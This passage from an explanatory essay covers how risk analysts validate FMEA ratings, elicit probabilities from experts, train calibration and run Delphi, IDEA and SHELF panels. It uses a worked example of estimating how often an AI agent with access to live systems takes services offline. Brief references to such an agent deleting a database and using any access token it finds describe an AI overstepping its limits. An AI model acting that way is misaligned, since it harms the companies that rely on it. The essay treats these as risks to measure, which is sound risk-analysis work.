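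The clinic's data are much less informative about detection. If one of the ten errors had turned up at the second check instead of the first, the split would have been seven and three. The estimated total would rise only to about 12, but the share of errors that escape both checks would go from 6% to 18%. With a split of nine and one, that share would be about 1%. The method also assumes that the two checks are equally good. If the second is more hurried, it will find fewer errors, and the formula will underestimate how many were left to find.

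A second comparison from the same clinic points to a fault in the scale itself. For errors in outlining the patient's organs, the clinic's counts gave an occurrence rating of 10, while the consensus rating was 6. Kim and colleagues explain that the clinic had logged every flaw, including a single missing slice far from the beam, whereas the consensus described errors that could harm the patient. The two RPNs were still similar, at about 200 and 186, because the clinic's errors were more common but less serious. Anyone using the occurrence ratings to estimate the failure rate would have been misled, because such a rating means little unless the team states how serious an error must be to count.

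Shebl had a related problem checking the two antibiotic teams' scores against hospital audits. One audit had found that only 10 of 34 patients on vancomycin received an appropriate starting dose. The teams' scale measured events per month, which depends on how many patients receive the drug, while the audit measured a share of patients. Several of the listed failures could also have caused the same wrong dose. A scale of failures per prescription would have removed the mismatch between the scale and the audit. *Risk analysis of analytical validations*, by Barends, Oldenhof and colleagues, goes further by proposing a version of FMEA for chemistry laboratories that replaces the categories with probabilities.

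The trust's incident reports were no better for checking the teams' occurrence ratings. Shebl and colleagues found little relation between the ratings and the number of reports. The teams expected most of the failures at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Taken at face value, this means the teams overestimated the frequency at least twelvefold.

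But staff report few of their errors. The same paper cites one study in which a reporting system caught about 6% of the adverse events found by a review of patients' records, and another in which reports caught 1% of prescribing errors. At those rates, a failure that happened every month for three years, or 36 times, would produce about two reports at most, and often none. We would therefore expect a nearly empty database even if the teams were right.

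### Failures missing from the list

Incident reports are better evidence of what a team overlooked, because a report of an unlisted failure reveals a gap even if other failures go unreported. Shebl and colleagues found 22 incidents from 2006 to 2009 within the scope of the two teams' work. Thirteen were of types the teams had foreseen. Of the other nine, two involved a prescription for the wrong route, and seven were omitted doses, which neither team had listed.

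With so few incidents, the true share of foreseeable incidents could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Both teams also partly anticipated the omitted doses. They had listed a drug that was out of stock, a patient without a cannula and a nurse who did not know about the prescription, any of which could lead to a missed dose. But neither team had listed the missed dose itself, and an entry for it would have drawn attention to the most frequently reported problem.

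*Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015) compared an FMEA of radiotherapy planning with two and a half years of reports from the same department. The FMEA team had listed 63 failures. Staff had reported 33 near misses, and 13 of those were not on the list. The team therefore missed 39% of the reported events, close to the 41% missed in the smaller antibiotic study. The paper gives the share missed as 17% because it divides by all 76 failures from either source, including the 43 that nobody had reported.

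The 13 missed events were less severe on average than the failures on the list. However, an earlier conference abstract of the work, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), reports that the department had logged three of the 13 as severe or critical. The FMEA contained dozens of failures, some potentially serious, that were not in the reports, so neither source could replace the other.

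The overlap between two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. In the antibiotic study, the second team's list contained 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If the second team found 34% of all the failures, the total was about 147. The two lists together contain 83 failures, so about 64 would be on neither list.

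This calculation assumes that the teams searched independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. Obvious failures tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. Teams with different professions look in different places, which makes it too high. Shebl also sometimes had to match entries written at different levels of detail. Even so, an overlap of 17 out of 50 makes it unlikely that either list was nearly complete.

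### From hospitals to new technology

These faults need different remedies. A team can fix much of what is wrong with the scale by defining each failure precisely and stating its rate per use. It can fix the scoring by averaging the members' ratings and keeping the individual ratings, so that readers can see the disagreement. Neither change adds missing failures to the list. Missing failures are the most serious fault for anyone who wants the total probability that a system will fail, because the FMEA in effect gives each of them a probability of zero.

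The hospital studies probably understate how often FMEA teams miss kinds of failure in new technology. The hospital teams were describing work that they or their colleagues did every day, yet about 40% of the reported incidents were of kinds they had not listed. Engineers assessing a new system have less experience to draw on. They also have no incident reports yet from which to correct their lists, as the hospitals could.

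Engineers with drawings, test results and years of practice might well score more consistently than Shebl's teams did. None of the members of those teams had taken part in an FMEA meeting before, and a drug round varies more from day to day than a machined part does. However, the limited evidence from outside hospitals is not encouraging. *Uma abordagem para FMEA baseada em métodos quantitativos* (Dalosto, 2018), a Brazilian thesis in production engineering, applied statistical tests of agreement to four FMEA cases and found that the scoring was subjective.

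Two teams assessing something completely new might give it the same occurrence score only because the carmakers' 2019 chart assigns a 10 to anything that new. They could still disagree completely about which failures were likely.

New systems also change quickly, and an FMEA can go out of date before anyone has tested it. When Shebl went to collect laboratory data, about a year after the teams had met, the laboratory had stopped testing blood samples in batches and replaced most of its handwritten forms, so some of the failures on the teams' lists could no longer happen. A company that updates its product every few months has even less time to compare ratings with results, but it can have two teams list possible failures separately before launch. If the lists barely overlap, neither is close to complete.

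## Asking one expert for a probability and training for calibration

Once a company has listed possible failures, an analyst can ask experts for the probability of the few that matter most. The Ontario physicists' scores moved closer together when the group rewrote vague entries as concrete scenarios. A single expert also needs a concrete scenario, so the analyst starts with the wording of the question.

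### From a worry to a question

Asking an expert "Could the agent fail badly?" isn't useful, because almost anything could, and the answer "possibly" can never be wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about predictions that use words such as "significantly". If a model instead predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage doesn't rise, its makers know they have something to fix.

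A better question names the event, the population, the period and the conditions, and gives a rule for deciding afterwards whether the event happened. For the agent, the analyst might write:

> Suppose 1,000 companies with 50 to 500 employees give this agent permission to change their live systems, use the vendor's default settings and keep backups on separate storage. Within 12 months, at how many of them will a change by the agent take a customer-facing service offline for at least four hours? An outage counts if the company's incident log lists the agent's change as a cause, even if a person approved the change or set the permissions wrongly.

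Amazon and its critics disagreed over whether an outage was the agent's fault or the user's, and the last clause settles that question in advance. The condition about backups matters because experts who imagine different backups will give different answers. The analyst can repeat the question for companies that keep backups in the same place as the data, as PocketOS did.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, rewrote official concerns about the Great Barrier Reef as measurable quantities. "Increased sea temperature" became the number of days with water above 28°C, and an outbreak of crown-of-thorns starfish became the density of starfish at one named reef. The agencies that collect the data checked the wording. For the agent, the equivalent check would be showing the question to the people who keep incident logs.

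Asking about 1,000 companies instead of one also gives the expert's uncertainty a clear meaning. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, point out that upper and lower limits on a frequency describe what the expert believes about an unknown rate, while limits on the probability of a single event have no such definition. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* still describes a procedure in which people give a lower limit, an upper limit and a best estimate for the probability that a published finding will replicate. Hanea and colleagues also recommend asking for the limits, because thinking about them may improve the best estimate, but they would use only the best estimate in later calculations. They add that nobody has properly tested whether it does improve.

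### Ways of answering

The simplest answer an expert can give is a direct probability, such as "0.4%". This is quick, but it doesn't show whether the expert has good evidence for 4 outages per 1,000 companies or has settled on a middling figure between 0 and 100.

An expert can express uncertainty about a failure rate by giving three percentiles. In the expert's judgment, the true rate has a 5% chance of being below the 5th percentile, a 50% chance of being below the 50th, and a 95% chance of being below the 95th. An expert who answers 1, 4 and 30 outages per 1,000 is claiming to be 90% sure that the rate is between 1 and 30.

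An imaginary bet can test whether an expert is really 90% sure that the true value lies within the range they gave. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) describes a version in which the expert chooses between two games. One pays $1,000 if the true value is inside the range, and the other pays $1,000 if the expert wins on a wheel with a 90% chance of winning. An expert who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure and should widen the range until the two games look equally good. The method works less well for rare events, because a 0.1% chance would cover only about a third of a degree of the wheel, and few people have a sense of whether they would prefer to bet on that.

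The four-step question, which Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, lets the expert choose the confidence level. It asks for:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best guess
4. the expert's confidence, as a percentage, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values.

Asking for the limits first keeps the expert from starting at a best guess and moving only slightly away from it. But one expert may then give a 60% range and another an 85% range, so the analyst has to rescale them to a common level before comparing them. With lowest value *L*, best guess *B*, highest value *U*, stated confidence *c* and standard confidence *s*, the usual formula stretches each side in proportion:

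$$L_s = B - (B - L)\,\frac{s}{c}, \qquad U_s = B + (U - B)\,\frac{s}{c}$$

Suppose an expert gives a low estimate of 1 outage per 1,000 companies, a high estimate of 20 and a best guess of 3, and is 60% confident that the true rate lies between the low and high estimates. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 1.5 (90/60), which gives 0 to 28.5 outages per 1,000 companies.

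That formula is only a convention. Under a normal distribution, going from 60% to 90% means stretching the range by a factor of 1.95, which puts the top at about 36 and the bottom below zero. Stretching the ratios instead of the distances, which suits quantities that can vary by factors of ten, gives a range of about 0.6 to 52. If the company's limit were 40 outages per 1,000, only this last range would include it. The analyst should therefore keep the original four numbers and ask the expert whether the rescaled range still looks right.

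### Ranges that are too narrow

Experts' ranges miss the true value far more often than their stated confidence implies. *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, reports that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value only about half the time. In one experiment, information technology professionals and students at a Californian university estimated quantities about both the IT industry and the university. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident, because the experts' ranges were centred closer to the true values but were also narrower.

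When an expert gives a range for a failure rate, the dangerous error is for the true rate to be above that range. If an expert's 90% ranges miss the true rate half the time, and the misses fall equally on both sides, the true rate will exceed the expert's 95th percentile about 25% of the time instead of 5%.

Changing the question format helps somewhat. In three studies, with groups of 21, 24 and 34 epidemiologists, public health specialists and ecologists, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, a much smaller gap than in earlier research. In two of the studies, the four-step question appeared to reduce overconfidence more than a three-point question, in which the analyst sets the confidence level. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the real benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to large.

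Another format makes the expert consider every possible value. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided the full range of outcomes into intervals and had people give each one a probability. For the agent, these might be 0 to 2 outages per 1,000 companies, 3 to 9, 10 to 29, 30 to 99, and 100 or more. An expert who would never have mentioned 100 outages now has to give a probability for that interval. The method did better than asking directly for a 90% range, whatever the width of the intervals. People who had used it also considered a broader range of values when they later returned to the ordinary question.

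### Anchors and vivid cases

People's estimates can shift towards a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel in front of each participant, rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. An analyst who asks whether a failure rate is "below the limit of 1 in 1,000" also supplies an anchor, and a more persuasive one, because it looks relevant. Hemming and colleagues included past data only where it was already public and the question would have been unclear without it.

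Estimates also depend on how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call availability. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues had students and members of the League of Women Voters estimate how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. The participants judged accidents to be about as deadly as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many people. Accidents make the news more often than deaths from disease do. Participants also tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, and they anchored on the first death toll they were given. Those told that electrocution killed about 1,000 people a year gave lower estimates for other causes than those told that car accidents killed about 50,000.

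Availability can push an estimate of the agent's failure rate either way. An expert who has read about a database that vanished in nine seconds will remember it better than thousands of uneventful deployments, and may guess too high. The same expert may give almost no probability to a failure that has never happened, because there is no example to remember.

### What calibration training involves

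Training for calibration mostly consists of quizzes with feedback. Kelly and Mandel studied a commercial online course that takes three or four hours. Participants answer true-or-false questions and say how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. They also give 90% ranges for quantities such as the year of Shakespeare's birth. After each quiz, they see the right answers and compare their success rate with the confidence they stated. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes how someone who learns they are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure can start saying 65% instead.

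The course also teaches participants a routine for each answer. They start with an extremely wide range, test it with the imaginary bet, assume that they are wrong and think of reasons why, then adjust for the errors they made in earlier quizzes. They take six quizzes in all.

### What the trials found

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the classic trial, in which participants answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each one, including a graph of their own calibration. They improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern, so half a day of training may give an analyst most of the benefit. But the skill carried over only modestly to several related tasks, and not at all to two others.

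Three to twelve months later, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of the trained people. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) compares them with 12 untrained people and eight specialists in probability judgment, including the two researchers. All answered 500 two-choice questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people.

| Group | Correct answers | Answers given as certain | "Certain" answers that were right | Sensitivity to difficulty |
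|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | 22.4% | 85% | 0.37 |
| Trained | 67% | 9.6% | 96% | 0.30 |
| Specialists | 75% | 7.7% | 97% | 0.60 |

The last column is the rise in people's confidence from hard to easy questions divided by the rise in their success rate, so a perfect judge would score 1. The trained group was better calibrated overall than the other two, but no better than the untrained group at noticing which questions were hard. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that the trained group may have been lucky, because the test happened to be about as difficult as its training questions. The eight specialists knew a lot about overconfidence and overcorrected for it, so all of them were underconfident.

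Larger and more realistic evidence comes from the forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned volunteers to a control group or to training that took less than an hour and covered base rates, averaging, updating and common biases. The volunteers then forecast events such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. Training improved Brier scores by 10 or 11% in the first year, depending on the version, and by 12%, 6% and 7% in the next three. In the second year, the score improved from 0.39 to 0.34, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0.5.

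These gains are modest but consistent, and random assignment makes it likely that the training caused them. They may not fully apply to an expert who estimates the agent's failure rate once, before launch, because the forecasters could revise their answers as news came in over nine months. Trained forecasters did so more often, making 4.3 forecasts per question in the third year, compared with 1.9 for untrained forecasters. Chang and colleagues found that this extra effort accounted for part of the improvement in some years.

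Kelly and Mandel conclude from a more recent trial that the commercial course mainly made people less confident, whether or not they needed to be. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts on the populations of large cities before and after the course. The analysts' 90% ranges were much too narrow before the course and improved a lot after it. But on true-or-false questions the analysts were already underconfident, and they became more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. If the trial had tested only ranges, the course would have looked like a clear success. There was no control group, so some of the change could have come from taking the test twice.

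For a rare failure, it's hard to know in advance whether lower confidence would improve an expert's estimate. An expert who becomes less sure that nothing will go wrong might raise an estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The new estimate is better if the true rate is 2%, but ten times too high if the true rate is 0.1%.

### Calibration and knowledge

Even successful calibration training doesn't teach an expert anything about the agent. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) tested this with questions about art history. Some participants received feedback on the accuracy of their probabilities, and others received lessons on the art itself. The feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The lessons did help with that, but they also increased overconfidence. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance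 of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal likewise improved people's calibration through feedback over four sessions of 55 forecasts. Stone and Opel report that these forecasts were of football games and that the feedback didn't make people better at picking out the likely winners.

An analyst who gives experts a long technical briefing before asking for probabilities may also need to give them calibration feedback, because the briefing alone could leave them better informed but more overconfident.

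Hemming and colleagues add a third ability, adapting knowledge to new circumstances. A security engineer may know a lot about human attackers and be well calibrated about them, yet misjudge an AI agent that makes different mistakes. Estimating how likely a new technology is to fail depends most on this ability, but neither quizzes nor briefings train it directly.

### From quiz questions to rare failures

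There is some evidence that general training carries over to other subjects. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports modest gains among 153 business students who made 52 football forecasts over 11 weeks, after less than 30 minutes of training. The analysts in Kelly and Mandel's study trained on general knowledge and improved their ranges for city populations. But football results and city populations are familiar quantities. Apart from some studies of undergraduates, Hanea and colleagues found no formal proof that training and feedback improve judgments in structured elicitation.

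The most useful lesson from the tournaments, to use comparison classes (also called reference classes), may also be the hardest to apply to new technology. When trained forecasters explained their reasoning, the most accurate forecasts came with explanations that used comparison classes. Forecasters chose when to use them, so the link may partly reflect who used them and when. Chang and colleagues argue that comparison classes help even with events that seem unique, such as Greece leaving the euro. An expert can likewise compare a new automation tool with earlier ones, but then faces the reference class problem.

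Estimating probabilities below 1% is harder than anything in the quizzes. In the 500-question study, the specialists were wrong on 3% of the answers they called certain, which is 30 times a limit of 1 in 1,000. Some of those errors may have been slips. The researchers excluded two other participants who had apparently picked the nearest city throughout a section that asked for the farthest. But experts also misread questions and rely on false assumptions, and an estimate of a very small probability has to allow for those mistakes. Suppose an expert calculates a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is wrong and the rate is really 1 in 20. The overall probability is then about 1 in 1,700, six times the original estimate.

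Breaking the failure into steps can avoid the need to ask for tiny numbers. An expert might say that the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of issuing a destructive command during the year, that permissions fail to stop it 1 time in 5, and that the backups then fail 1 time in 20. Multiplying these gives 1 in 1,000, and each step is common enough for people to have some experience of it. But each probability must assume that the earlier steps have happened. A company that is careless with permissions is probably careless with backups too, and if its backups fail 1 time in 4, the answer rises to 1 in 200. Errors also multiply, so if three estimates are each half the true value, the result is one-eighth of the true value.

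Shared causes make calibration hard to judge. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argue in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that, without feedback on outcomes, even a perfectly consistent person should expect to be calibrated only on events they regard as independent. The expert in the earlier example gives every company a 1.05% chance of an outage because the agent's design is equally likely to be sound or flawed. After thousands of deployments, the observed rate will be close to 0.1% if the design is sound or 2% if it is flawed, so the expert will look miscalibrated either way without having reasoned badly. Kadane and Lichtenstein therefore suggest that training people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

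That goes too far as practical advice, because most people's ranges are too narrow even on unrelated questions, and a short course can widen them. The analyst can make the course more relevant by asking about low failure rates in neighbouring fields, such as how many hard drives in 1,000 fail in a year or how often a software update causes an outage. Hanea and colleagues recommend using practice questions from the experts' own field alongside neutral ones. This practice would at least show whether an expert can tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000 where failure counts exist.

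## How experts exchange views in Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Experts usually give different answers to the same question, sometimes because one knows something the others don't and sometimes because one has misread the question or guessed badly. Discussion can help them share knowledge and correct mistakes, but they may also defer to whoever is most senior or most stubborn. The Delphi method, the IDEA protocol and SHELF are sets of rules for exchanging knowledge while limiting the pressure to defer.

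### Delphi

The RAND Corporation designed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than an ordinary meeting would. Rowe and Wright (2001) describe the classic version in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. In the first round, each panelist lists the issues that matter, and a facilitator merges the replies into a questionnaire. In the second round, the panelists answer it with numerical estimates. The facilitator sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. Panelists can then revise their estimates, and the facilitator may ask anyone whose estimate falls outside the quartiles to give reasons, which the others read without knowing who wrote them.

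The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. The panelists never speak to each other, and the facilitator takes the mean or median of the last round as the group's estimate.

Most users skip the open first round to save time, but with a new technology, that round gives panelists a chance to name failures the analyst has missed.

### IDEA

In IDEA, experts estimate privately, hold a discussion, and then estimate privately again. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends 10 to 20 participants and explains how to run IDEA remotely. After an introductory conference call, the experts have about two weeks to research the questions and send in their best estimates and ranges. They may consult anyone except each other. The analyst converts the ranges to a common confidence level and plots everyone's answers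 on one graph under code names.

The facilitator then opens the discussion by contrasting answers and asking, for example, what could make the true value as high as the highest estimates. The experts explain their reasoning, challenge each other's evidence and check that they have read the question the same way. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these, usually with a simple average.

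### SHELF

SHELF also starts with private estimates, but it ends with a joint one. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, recommends four to eight experts, who normally meet in person. Before the meeting, they receive a dossier of the evidence and can add to it, so that the discussion does not depend on what each expert happens to remember. At the meeting, they agree on an exact definition of the quantity. Each expert then privately writes down a lowest and highest plausible value, a median and quartiles.

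The facilitator reveals all the answers and asks the experts to explain their differences. The group then judges what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing all the estimates and hearing the discussion. The facilitator often names three values and asks what probability the observer would give to the true value being above or below each one. Software fits a distribution to the answers, and the experts adjust it until they all accept it.

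Experts still disagree after a day's discussion, so asking them for one shared belief would lead to deadlock or a pretence of agreement. They can more easily agree on how an outside observer would weigh their arguments. O'Hagan reports that in his experience no group has ever failed to do so, though this is little evidence that their answers are accurate.

Readers should check whether a group recorded its reasons for departing from the experts' private estimates, as O'Hagan's own example shows. In 2014, five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over in the UK would change by 2035. They agreed on a 20% probability that the rate would rise by more than 4%, although four of the five had privately put the probability at 25% or more. O'Hagan says the experts had reasons for the lower figure, but nobody wrote them down, and he concedes that readers will rightly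 wonder whether the figure is defensible.

### Where the rules require agreement

Only some structured elicitation methods aim at consensus, though many people assume they all do. Hemming and colleagues, in their Great Barrier Reef study, trace this assumption partly to the policies of the International Union for Conservation of Nature and the UN's climate panel, which call for consensus in group judgments but give little advice on how to reach it.

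| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF | FMEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What experts see | Summary of the answers, sometimes with unsigned reasons | Every answer, under code names | Every answer | Whatever members say in the meeting |
| When they talk | Never | Between the two estimates | After the private estimates | Throughout |
| What they revise | Their own estimates | Their own estimates | The group answers a new question together | The team's rating |
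| Who produces the final number | The facilitator, with a mean or median | The analyst, usually with an average | The group | The team |
| Agreement | Allowed | Not a goal | Required, on an impartial observer's view | Required, on the rating |

Delphi estimates often converge, but Rowe and Wright say it is a mistake to hold extra rounds to force agreement on panelists who have good reasons to differ. IDEA's designers tell the facilitator not to seek consensus. Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, describes consensus as that method's purpose, but the experts do not have to give up their own opinions to reach it. Members of an FMEA team, by contrast, have to accept one rating as the team's own.

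Whether agreement is useful depends on what the client wants. Teaching slides from the University of Bristol (2013) distinguish three goals: a political compromise, a census of scientists' views, and a consensus based on evidence. An analyst who wants a census would lose the information they need if the experts all settled on one number.

### Five experts and one missing fact

Suppose five experts estimate how many of 1,000 companies will have a serious outage caused by the new AI agent in its first year. Three software developers say 3, 5 and 8, a security engineer says 40, and a well-known professor says 2. Only the security engineer knows that the vendor's default settings let the agent use any access token it finds. The professor offers no evidence, but says that after 25 years in the field you learn that such systems don't fail like that.

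The table shows two ways the exchange could go, one in which the experts respond to the fact about the access tokens and one in which they defer to the professor.

| Expert | First estimate | After responding to the fact | After deferring to the professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 3 | 20 | 2 |
| Developer 2 | 5 | 25 | 3 |
| Developer 3 | 8 | 30 | 3 |
| Security engineer | 40 | 40 | 10 |
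| Professor | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Median | 5 | 25 | 3 |
| Mean | 11.6 | 26 | 4 |

If the company will accept no more than 20 outages per 1,000, the two exchanges lead to opposite decisions.

The fact should change the estimates because the others can check it in the vendor's documentation and it is directly relevant to how an outage could happen. How much is a matter of judgment, since nobody can tell from a loose setting how often the agent will misuse it. The professor's experience may be a good reason to take the professor's estimate seriously, but that estimate is already in the average, and repeating it with more authority adds no evidence.

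In a Delphi that reports only medians, the other experts would not learn about the access tokens. The security engineer would see a median of 5 and might decide that their own estimate of 40 was a mistake. The classic version does much better, because the facilitator would ask the security engineer and the professor, whose estimates fall outside the quartiles of 3 and 8, for their reasons. The developers would then read about the tokens alongside an anonymous remark that such systems don't fail like that.

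In IDEA, the facilitator would ask what could make the number as high as 40, and the security engineer would explain. If the experts talk by phone or in a room, they will know when the professor is speaking. But a developer who doesn't openly disagree with the professor can still write down 25 in private afterwards.

In SHELF, the facilitator would ask the professor to point to evidence in the dossier. The group would then consider how an impartial observer would weigh a documented setting against an unsupported opinion. This lets the professor accept a higher number without having to retract an opinion. But the developers have to answer in front of the professor, so a good result depends more on the facilitator. To help prevent this problem, O'Hagan also advises against inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another expert, and suggests that an eminent expert with fixed opinions send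 them in writing instead.

An FMEA team might not notice the disagreement. With the usual rounding up, the traditional occurrence chart converts the five first estimates to ratings of 6, 6, 6, 7 and 5, which makes a twentyfold difference look like near-unanimity. A team using the rating guide that averages scores from neighbouring bands would enter a 6, which stands for 1 in 80, and could move to the next line before the security engineer had explained anything.

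### Experiments with Delphi groups

In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright counted the experiments that had compared Delphi with simpler ways of using a group. Delphi was more accurate than the average estimate of people who never interacted in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties.

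The first of these scores is less decisive than it looks, because only five of the 12 favourable studies found a significant improvement over the rounds, according to Rowe and Wright's 2001 chapter. Two of those five may have reported the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or by too little to rule out chance. In the remaining two, it was better only under certain conditions. In one of these two, the panels became more accurate about when an event would happen but not about whether it would happen at all, which is a problem for anyone estimating failure probabilities.

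Delphi's record against ordinary discussion is also weaker when two papers that did not measure accuracy on numerical questions are excluded. Graefe and Armstrong (2010) removed them in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, which left Delphi with three wins, one loss and two ties.

Graefe and Armstrong then ran their own comparison, randomly assigning 227 students to 44 small groups and asking each group ten factual questions with percentages as answers. Some groups held an open meeting, some used a two-round Delphi, and some traded bets on the answers in a prediction market. The rest used the nominal group technique, in which people estimate alone, talk, and estimate alone again, much as in IDEA. Eight specialists they consulted beforehand all expected the open meetings to do no better than any of the structured methods.

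Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi was more accurate than the open meetings on two of the ten questions and matched them on the other eight. The markets were less accurate than the meetings on three questions and more accurate on none. Delphi was also more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates, while the nominal groups and markets improved little on it. These results support a modest preference for Delphi, at least on questions where nobody has special knowledge.

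The kind of feedback panelists exchange seems to matter more than the number of rounds. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright compared panels that saw only the group's averages, panels that saw only each other's reasons, and panels that answered again without feedback. People who read reasons changed their estimates less often than the others, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth. People in the other two conditions made larger changes, which did not tend to improve their accuracy. In two other studies, people who received feedback, mostly averages without reasons, did no better than people who answered again without feedback, and sometimes did worse.

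Rowe and Wright recommend sending every panelist's reasons along with the average. Many of the experiments they reviewed did not do this. They also relied heavily on students and almanac questions, so they tested a weaker Delphi than a careful analyst would run.

### IDEA's second round

The best evidence on IDEA comes from the Great Barrier Reef study, in which 76 people in eight groups estimated quantities that scientists later measured. Of the 58 who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. The typical participant improved on about two-thirds of the estimates they changed.

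The gains for the groups were smaller. Six of the eight groups became more accurate, but when a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only about 52% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% after it, a difference of one question out of 13. The ranges were no wider on average, so the improvement did not come from giving vaguer answers.

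Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering twice. This is a serious possibility because people in some Delphi studies did as well without feedback.

One group's estimates of crown-of-thorns starfish show how much a single correction can change an average. The group's average fell from 10.16 starfish per two-minute survey before discussion to 0.32 afterwards, and the true figure was 0.14. Only three people changed their answers. However, all but one member had put the number at 0.5 or less before the discussion, so taking the median would have removed most of the error without it. The revised average was also still above 0.22, the density at which Australian marine scientists start to suspect an outbreak, while the true figure was below it, so a manager relying on the revised average could still have made the wrong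 decision.

### Convergence and accuracy

Estimates generally move closer together over the rounds of a Delphi, but this alone doesn't show that they are becoming more accurate. In the example of the five experts, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates falls from 38 to 25 when they respond to the fact. It falls further, from 38 to 8, when they defer to the professor, even though that is the worse exchange.

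Experts may agree because they rely on the same source. If the three developers all based their first estimates on the vendor's trial, their answers amount to one piece of evidence, and discussion will only confirm what each of them already thought. One of the ties in Rowe and Wright's count came from an experiment in which all the panelists had the same information, so they had nothing to learn from each other. O'Hagan likewise advises facilitators not to treat an argument as twice as valid because two people make it.

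Conformity can also narrow the spread of estimates, even when answers are anonymous. A panelist who sees that the median is 5 may move towards it just to avoid standing out. *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, a comparison of Delphi with prediction markets, lists this pressure among Delphi's possible drawbacks. The reef study found little sign of it. The typical participant changed only three of 13 best estimates, which suggests that people were more inclined to keep their first answers than to follow the group.

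Convergence improves accuracy only when the panelists who hold to their estimates are the ones who know most. In Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, the panelists who were most accurate at the start changed their estimates least, so the average moved towards theirs. A confident panelist who is wrong would pull the average away from the right answer.

Finally, the spread can shrink because people leave. If the security engineer is too busy for the second round, the estimates run from 2 to 8 instead of 2 to 40, and the mean drops from 11.6 to 4.5, although nobody has changed their mind. In the reef study, 18 of the 76 participants withdrew after the first round, mostly because they were too busy with other work. They had been about as accurate as those who stayed. Leaving them out of the final averages made the groups slightly more accurate, because those who stayed later improved. Excluding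 people who withdraw is reasonable for an average group, but it would be a bad rule in the security engineer's case. The analyst should at least keep a departing expert's comments in front of the others and publish the first-round estimates, so readers can see why the range narrowed.

### What experts gain by talking

Discussion is particularly good at exposing misread questions, which cause errors that would go unnoticed if the answers were only averaged. Even after the data agencies' check, two of the 14 reef questions were ambiguous, and the answers to them varied widely until the facilitator clarified them. One participant also used the discussion to explain that an estimate of 60 starfish should have been 0.6.

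A short discussion may not be enough to clear up misunderstandings. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues gave experts five minutes per question in a two-hour IDEA workshop, and confirmed only in later conversations that two of them had misunderstood what they were estimating. Written instructions can also fail. O'Hagan reports that when the European Food Safety Authority first tried a Delphi that asked for probability distributions, the answers showed that experts had either not read the emailed instructions or not fully understood them.

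Discussion also brings out information that only one person has, and the experiments probably understate this benefit. Graefe and Armstrong chose questions on which no student was likely to have special knowledge, so their open meetings had little such information to bring out. Experts on a new technology usually differ more in what they know. But the students also had no bosses and no reputations to protect, so the experiments probably understate the pressure to conform as well.

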